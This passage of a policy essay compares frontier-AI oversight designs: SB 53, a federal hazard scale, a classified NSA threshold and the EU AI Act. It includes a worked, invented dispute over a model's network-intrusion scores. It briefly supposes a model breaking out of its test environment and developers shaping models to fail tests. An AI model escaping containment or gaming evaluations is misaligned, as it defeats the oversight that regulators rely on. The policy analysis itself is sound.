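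The first recommendation would fix the biggest weakness of SB 53 by separating the developer, the standard-setter and the assessor. The details matter more for the shutdown power, the "kill switch" in LAist's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). An emergency order has to come before a full hearing, so to be fair it would need a quick review afterwards and an expiry date. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, praised the report's detailed guidance on these powers, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026).

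None of this is law yet. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January. California bills usually take effect the January after they pass, as Moses points out, so an ordinary bill passed in 2027 would not apply until 2028. A bill passed by a two-thirds vote could take effect sooner.

### A federal hazard scale

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a short proposal that circulated in Washington in November, would create one national scale of AI hazards. The document names no author or organization, so readers cannot tell what its writers stand to gain. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Energy Department's laboratories, and defense, intelligence and health agencies would define its levels and the safeguards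 for each, and publish it within six months. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, with full access to models and facilities.

The proposal has two models, and they work differently. The Energy Department sorts its nuclear facilities into three hazard categories. An accident at a Category 1 facility could have significant effects beyond the site. Category 2 is for significant effects elsewhere on the site, and Category 3 for effects only close to the accident. In practice, the category depends largely on how much radioactive material a building holds. The department publishes a threshold quantity for each material, and a building with several materials adds up the fractions. If it has 60 percent of the threshold for one and 50 percent for another, the total is:

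0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1

That is more than 1, so the building goes into the higher category, although neither material would have put it there alone.

Quantity means little for software, but the rule about mixtures covers a case that AI rules miss, where two models may be dangerous only in combination. De Mooy similarly warns that some risks come from systems of interacting agents, and that no test of a single model will detect them. Evaluators would have to test the models together. Their scores can't be added like radiation doses, because two models that can each do half of an attack may or may not be able to do all of it.

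Biosafety levels, the proposal's other model, run from 1 to 4 and set the precautions for laboratories that handle microbes. They depend on the work as well as the microbe. During the COVID-19 pandemic, US laboratories could run routine diagnostic tests on patients' samples at level 2, but they needed level 3 to grow the virus. An AI scale could likewise put one model at a low level when it answers customers' questions and at a higher one when it runs experiments on its own successor. This brings use back into the classification, but in a form that an examiner can observe, since it is much easier to check what a laboratory does with a virus than why it does it.

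However, laboratories usually assess their own work with help from a safety committee at the same institution, so even published biosafety levels leave much of the decision to the institution itself. The resident examiners would improve on this, but the proposal doesn't say whether they, the agencies or the company would assign a level to a particular model. It also sets no burden of proof, appeals process or schedule for revision. One of its better ideas is to test the levels against real incidents, which are among the few things evaluators can use to calibrate a scale. If a model that broke out of its test environment were rated at the lowest level, for example, the scale would need correcting.

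Members of Congress have turned similar ideas into bills. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced one of them on November 19. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the resulting draft, the SAFE AI Act, with two others. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

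| Bill | Who tests | Notable feature |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government safety standards before internal or external use |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Developers need approval before each release |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organizations | No binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act is the closest of these to the hazard scale. The commerce secretary's power to issue emergency halting orders would take effect almost immediately, but most of the act's other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Until then, the government could halt a model without having standards to judge it by.

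### A classified threshold

Of the four designs, only the NSA's threshold for covered frontier models has a criterion that outsiders cannot read, though this secrecy does keep developers from training their models to fail the tests.

There is also little reason to hide the threshold. A developer that knows it can stop just short of it, but drivers also slow down to just under a speed limit, and that is mostly what the limit is for. If a model slightly below the threshold is still too dangerous, the threshold is in the wrong place. A model that only appears to be below it is a bigger concern, and keeping the test questions secret guards against that better than keeping the threshold secret.

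De Mooy notes that the American government has for decades published export control thresholds, such as encryption key length and computer hardware performance, so that companies can work out their obligations, while keeping its assessment methods classified. De Mooy would apply the same approach to AI. Developers would use a published figure for compute or capability to see which models need a review, but the figure would not determine whether a model was dangerous.

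The main problem with a secret threshold is that nobody can effectively contest a verdict. Suppose the NSA tells a developer that its model is over the threshold. The developer may think the agency used an unrealistic harness, but it can't show that the error mattered without knowing how far over the threshold the model was. If the agency makes the opposite mistake and clears a dangerous model, the public won't know there was anything to contest.

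De Mooy proposes several remedies that would keep the questions secret. The government would state which capabilities count and what standard of evidence it applies. A developer would get written reasons, with narrow redactions, and could appeal to a different authority. The review would have a deadline, after which the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power. The deadline would make the reviewer bear the consequences of delay, which is fair to developers but risky if the reviewer is short of staff. A safer version would allow release at the deadline only if early results were below the threshold.

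Here is how the designs compare with the requirements:

| Requirement | EU AI Act | SB 53 | Federal hazard scale | NSA threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published criterion | Compute figure, but no assumed attacker | Each developer writes its own | Within six months | No |
| Common tests | Not for the compute presumption | No | Not specified | Yes, but classified |
| Burden of proof | On the developer above 10²⁵ | Each developer decides | Not specified | Not public |
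| Separate assessor | Experts can advise, but the Commission decides | No | Resident examiners, with an unclear role | No |
| Access to evidence | The Commission can demand it | Some reports go to the state | Full | Voluntary |
| Appeal with a deadline | Reassessment after six months | No | Not specified | None made public |
| Scheduled revision | The Commission can change the figure | Developers can revise at any time | Not specified | Not public |

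The EU comes closest to meeting the procedural needs, though its criterion is a poor guide to particular dangers. The hazard scale is the most promising on access and matching safeguards to risks, but it is still an outline.

### One disputed model, step by step

A better design would combine the EU's burden of proof and outside alerts with a published hazard scale, resident examiners and secret test questions. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Frontier Scenario* describes a fictional dispute under a similar system, in which federal testers rate a company's model as more capable of cyberattacks than the company did. The case below borrows several of that scenario's steps and deadlines, and uses the hacking criterion and burden of proof described earlier. Its test results are invented.

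1. A developer tells the regulator that it wants to start using a new model internally in 45 days. In its own tests, the model broke into 9 of 100 simulated networks, which would put it under the line.
2. A team from a national laboratory has 30 days to test the model without its safeguards. These testers are not the examiners who work at the company, and they did not write the criterion. They use networks the developer has never seen. The model breaks into 34 of 100.
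3. The examiners send the company a letter with the result and the reasons for it. The company has seven days to accept the finding or appeal.
4. The company appeals on two grounds. It says the testers' budget of $2,000 per attempt was too generous, and that their software gave the model a map of each network, which the attacker in the criterion would not have.
5. An appeal panel has 14 days to rule. It rejects the first objection because the published protocol sets the budget, so the company should have raised this at the last revision. It accepts the second and orders a new test without the maps. The model now breaks into 24 networks.
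6. With 24 successes, the model is in the range where the burden of proof decides. The company cannot rule out danger, so it must apply filters and access limits. The government has not proved danger, so it cannot block the model altogether.
7. The regulator publishes the class, the three scores and the panel's reasons. The networks stay secret.

The review takes 30 + 7 + 14 = 51 days, so the company starts using the model six days late. The company and the testers may still disagree about how dangerous the model is, but they know which restrictions apply and why. The next scheduled revision of the protocol can add an explicit rule that testers must not provide a map.

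In the fictional version by Americans for Responsible Innovation, the company wrote the threshold itself, subject to minimum standards, and the dispute never became public. Publishing the outcome seems better, because other developers need to know they will get the same treatment. The scenario does have a good way to spread what evaluators learn. After the dispute, the regulator makes the stronger testing method a minimum for all companies, which have 60 days to update their frameworks.

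This procedure would also have helped with Fable 5. The government would have had to say whether it was judging one bypass or the model without any safeguards, and Anthropic could have contested the answer.

### Objections

Fixed tests quickly become outdated. A protocol that specified last year's harness would have missed the results that NVIDIA's agent system later got from Claude Opus 5. But the criterion can stay the same between revisions while the tests change. The protocol could require testers to use the best harness known at the time, and to retest a model when someone publishes a much better one. A model's class might then change after release, which would be awkward for its customers, but the new class would be accurate.

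A more serious version of this objection is that many of the tests do not exist. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a federal plan for relying on evaluation methods, measures of recursive self-improvement and certified assessors that are not yet available, and predicts that the work will take years. The best reply is to begin with hacking, where testers can check automatically whether an attack worked, and add biology and loss of control later. Until then, the shared system would not cover some of the worst dangers, and developers would still have to apply their own thresholds there.

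Governments may also abuse the power to classify. An administration could delay a company's model because it dislikes the company, or favor a company whose executives support it. Some observers suspected a hidden motive behind the Fable 5 directive. Published criteria and an appeal would make such abuse harder, because officials would have to give reasons that a panel could compare with their treatment of other companies. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* would also limit examiners to national security and keep them out of content moderation and business decisions. These protections are weaker if the government can bypass the procedure by using another law, as it probably did in June, so a statute would have to prohibit this or require the same evidence.

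Foreign developers may stay outside the system. A government can set conditions for selling a model in its territory, and the EU's rules apply to American companies that do business in the EU. It has much less control over a model like Kimi K3, which people can download from abroad. But evaluators can test such a model without its developer's consent, as the British and American institutes did, and hospitals and banks could learn from its class what attackers can now do. Strict rules at home could still shift users and developers towards less careful companies, which is a good reason to keep restrictions in proportion to the danger and to consider what open models can already do before ordering a recall.

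Several governments may also produce several classifications. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that a federal law should override state ones because a regulatory patchwork is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating." Taking a different test in every state would be expensive for companies, but governments can share a test without adopting the same rules. For example, California and Texas could both rely on a test in which a model broke into 24 of 100 networks, even if California then required a shutdown plan and Texas required nothing.
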